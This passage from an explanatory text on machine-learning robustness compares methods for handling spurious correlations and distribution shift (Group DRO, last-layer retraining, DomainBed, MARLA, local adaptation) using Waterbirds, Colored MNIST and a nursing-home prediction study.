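Each group has a weight that grows with its loss. At each step, the procedure multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model using the weighted loss. Suppose η is 0.01 and two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the second group would have 2.7 times the weight of the first.

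To test the method, the researchers built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell water birds from land birds, and 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*). The smallest group, water birds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

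Group DRO at first achieved little on some datasets. With ordinary settings, both plain training and Group DRO fitted every Waterbirds training image, including all 56 in the smallest group. Once every group's training loss is near zero, no group is left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in that case. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods on photographs of faces, but on Waterbirds it was 60.0% with plain training and 76.9% with Group DRO.

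The researchers then made weight decay 10,000 times stronger, so that the networks could no longer fit all the training data. The plain network stopped fitting many of the rare images, and its worst-group accuracy on test data fell to 21.3%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Because training loss underestimates test loss more in small groups, the researchers also added C/√n to the loss of each group with n examples, which raised accuracy by another 5.9 points. The next table gives worst-group accuracy after a wider search for good settings. "Reweighted" means that training sampled every group equally often.

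| Task | Smallest group | Plain training | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in faces | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting alone achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks. Reweighting failed on the sentence task because the network fitted the rarest group extremely closely at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by reducing a group's weight once its loss is low.

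The model doesn't need group labels once it is deployed, but someone has to label the background of every training image. Such labeling is feasible only for shortcuts that people have already thought of.

### Retraining the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each class. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting, which trains a network in the ordinary way, then freezes its features and retrains only the last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

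The linear classifier for cows and camels shows why this can work. If half the cows and half the camels in the small set stand on grass, the background no longer helps to predict the label, so the retrained classifier should give it little or no weight.

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, report that retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced set gives a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.6% for Group DRO and 70.8% for plain training. The retraining takes little computation and needs group labels only for the balanced set. The result suggests that the plainly trained network had learned to recognise the birds quite well, and that much of its reliance on the background came from how the last layer combined the features.

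The method works only if the frozen features contain the information the new task needs. If a network never learned to detect a camel's shape, no last layer can use it. The method also requires knowing which groups to balance. On a second image benchmark, MetaShift, it reached only 72.8% for the worst group, compared with 61.3% for plain training.

### Comparing the methods with plain training

Researchers had often tested new methods against weak versions of plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testing framework, to compare the methods on equal terms. Its first version covered nine methods, including plain training, and seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out each setting in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

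Every method has hyperparameters to tune, such as IRM's λ, and normally a developer can tune them only on data from the training settings. The researchers also tried tuning on data from the test setting, to see how well the methods could do with information a developer would not have. The table gives average accuracy for four of the methods. CORAL makes the features' averages and correlations similar across training settings.

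| Method | All seven sets, tuned on training settings | All seven sets, tuned on test setting | Colored MNIST, tuned on training settings | Colored MNIST, tuned on test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, no matter how the researchers tuned it. IRM's small lead in the second column came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it was nearly two points behind plain training.

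The Colored MNIST columns show how much IRM depends on tuning. When the test setting has the reversed colours, a network that uses colour scores about 85% on the training settings, and one that ignores it scores about 75%. A developer who picks the network with the higher score on the training settings will therefore pick the one that fails on the test setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its hyperparameters.

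Group DRO did poorly on Colored MNIST because DomainBed treats each training setting as a single group. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training setting and 90% in the other, so no mixture of the two resembles the test setting, where colour agrees 10% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues had already made this objection to robust methods in general, showing that such methods amount to minimising a weighted average of the training settings' losses. Group DRO succeeded on Waterbirds, which has different kinds of groups. They pair both kinds of bird with both backgrounds, so a mixture of them can have any correlation between bird and background, including a reversed one.

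The comparison has been influential, but it does not prove the methods are useless. The researchers used larger networks and stronger data augmentation than most earlier work, and said competing methods might also improve with similar changes. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right that most popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes shortcuts harmful, the other datasets in the comparison were unlikely to reveal the benefit of a method that removed shortcuts.

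Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, studied why domain generalization methods fail. They froze a trained network's features and used the test labels to check whether any last layer could classify the test images correctly. If none could, the problem was in the features. If one could, they checked whether a single last layer could work for both the training and the test settings, and whether training had found it.

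On Colored MNIST, most methods made the features similar across the training settings, but the features still differed in the test setting. On the tumour patches from Camelyon17, making the features more similar across hospitals made them less useful for recognising tumours at new hospitals. Freezing the features and tuning only the classifier improved results considerably, even for the simplest methods, which is consistent with the later success of last-layer retraining.

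To make a network less dependent on backgrounds, Yadav and colleagues cut the object out of each training image and generated four new backgrounds for it. They trained the network to give the same object similar features on every background, then finished the training with Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.5% on Waterbirds, almost the same as the 92.3% for last-layer retraining. The gain was larger on MetaShift, at 81.7% against 72.8%. When the researchers used the generated images without aligning the features, accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, slightly below the 91.6% they reported for Group DRO without generated images. More varied images alone were evidently not enough, and the method still requires someone to know that the background is the problem.

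### When nobody knows the groups

Leaving a group off the list given to Group DRO can make the method harmful. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any division into groups contains at least one group whose omission either leaves plain training as good as Group DRO on the remaining groups or allows Group DRO to choose a model that is worse for the omitted group. The proof does not establish how often this happens. In earlier experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO could keep worst-group accuracy high when the listed groups were imperfect, so a rough list may still be useful.

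Gourabathina and colleagues designed a method called MARLA that needs no group labels. Its premise is that the examples a network gets wrong tend to have features in common. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the remaining 20% and weight each example by e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label and γ is a setting.
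3. Find the few directions in which the features of the heavily weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the network's scores that can use only those directions.

With γ = 5, an example whose correct label got a probability of 10% counts 55 times as much as one whose correct label got 90%. The restriction in the last step is a rank constraint, which prevents the correction from changing the classifier in unrelated ways. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0%, compared with 90.1% with it. The researchers chose the settings according to accuracy on the worst class, so they used no group labels at any point:

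| Data | Worst group, plain training | Worst group, MARLA | Average, plain training | Average, MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| Hair colour in faces | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Online comments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 91.4% |
| Relation between two sentences | 66.4% | 69.7% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 79.6% |
| Intensive-care records | 72.1% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
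| Heart patients | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

These are good results for a method given no information about the groups. But the improvement for heart patients is within the margin of error, and the one on chest X-rays came with a nine-point drop in average accuracy. A much simpler method, which retrains the last layer with equal numbers of examples from each class, reached 74.6% for the worst X-ray group, so most of the X-ray gain probably comes from correcting for rare diagnoses.

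MARLA also relies on correct labels. The model usually assigns a low probability to a wrong label, so MARLA gives that example a large weight. If annotators called tweets offensive because they misread the dialect, the method could strengthen the error. Like last-layer retraining, it can't add information that the features lack, and it can't correct a failure that never appears in the 20% of data it adapts to.

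### Collecting data from the new setting

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remarked that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small labelled set of them, because that would be easier than finding a method that works from photographs alone. Retraining on new labels is also the only method here that can correct concept shift, because it does not assume that the right answers have stayed the same.

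*External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The tool predicts whether nursing-home residents will need help with nine everyday activities, such as eating and bathing, now or up to a year later. Its developers trained it on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where 97% of the patients were men and the average age was about 72. Ngana and colleagues applied it to 843,836 residents of other nursing homes, where most residents were women and the average age was about 80.

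They first tested the original models unchanged. They then continued training them on records from 80% of the new residents and tested the result on the other 20%. For comparison, they also built new models from scratch on the same records. The table gives the average AUROC for models that do not use an earlier assessment of the resident's abilities:

| Prediction for | Original data | New homes, unchanged | New homes, adapted | New homes, rebuilt |
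|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.795 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| 3 months | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| 6 months | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| 12 months | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.683 | 0.682 |

Adaptation recovered about half of the lost performance on current predictions and about two thirds on later ones. Rebuilding the models did no better, so the remaining gap is probably due to residents whose needs are harder to predict from these records. More training of the same kind would therefore be unlikely to close it.

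A second set of models, which do use an earlier assessment, reached an AUROC of 0.96 after adaptation for every period. The researchers attribute this to the earlier assessments, but the original models also used them, and their AUROC still fell to 0.772 at 12 months. Surprisingly, needs a year ahead were as predictable as current ones, and the study does not fully explain why.

The researchers also tried adaptation with less data, from 0.01% to 50% of the training portion, or about 70 to 340,000 people if they sampled by resident. Even small samples helped, and each increase brought less improvement than the last. The researchers argue that adaptation suits organisations with little data. This is plausible, but the comparison with rebuilt models in the table uses the full training portion, and few nursing homes have records on some 675,000 residents. The researchers also measured adaptation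 only by AUROC. The unchanged models had an expected calibration error of 0.23 to 0.36, so a home that wanted to use the predicted risks would have to check whether adaptation had corrected them.

Using local records recovered only part of the performance that the appendicitis models lost in Düsseldorf, and such records can be misleading if a model's own predictions have influenced them.

The methods also differ in what the developer has to pay for:

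| Method | What the developer needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled inputs from the new setting | Answers are unchanged, and every kind of new input occurs in training |
| IRM | Labelled data from several settings | The shortcut varies between them and the core feature does not |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Only the proportions of the groups change |
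| Last-layer retraining | A small labelled set with balanced groups | The features already contain what the task needs |
| MARLA | Some labelled training data held back | The same failures occur in the held-back data |
| Local adaptation | Labelled data from the new setting | The new setting stays as it was when the data were collected |

Only importance weighting and local adaptation require data from the new setting. For the other methods, developers must label groups or gather training data from several sources, but they can use the resulting model in many places. Local adaptation has to be repeated in each place and after each substantial change.

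A few new labels can still help a lot. If the developer with 1,000 road images labels another 100 taken at night, the effective sample size rises from 360 to about 650. Labelling 400 instead raises it to nearly 1,300, and the developer can also use those images to check whether the right answers have changed. An annotator might need a few days to label the road scenes. Tumour patches need a pathologist. Nursing homes already record residents' abilities in routine assessments, so their labels cost almost nothing extra.

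Labels can also take time to arrive. A nursing home without past records that wanted to adapt the 12-month prediction model would have to wait a year to learn which of its first predictions were right. Meanwhile, it could leave the predictions to its staff, try a method that needs no new labels, or use the unchanged model, whose AUROC of 0.592 is not much better than guessing.
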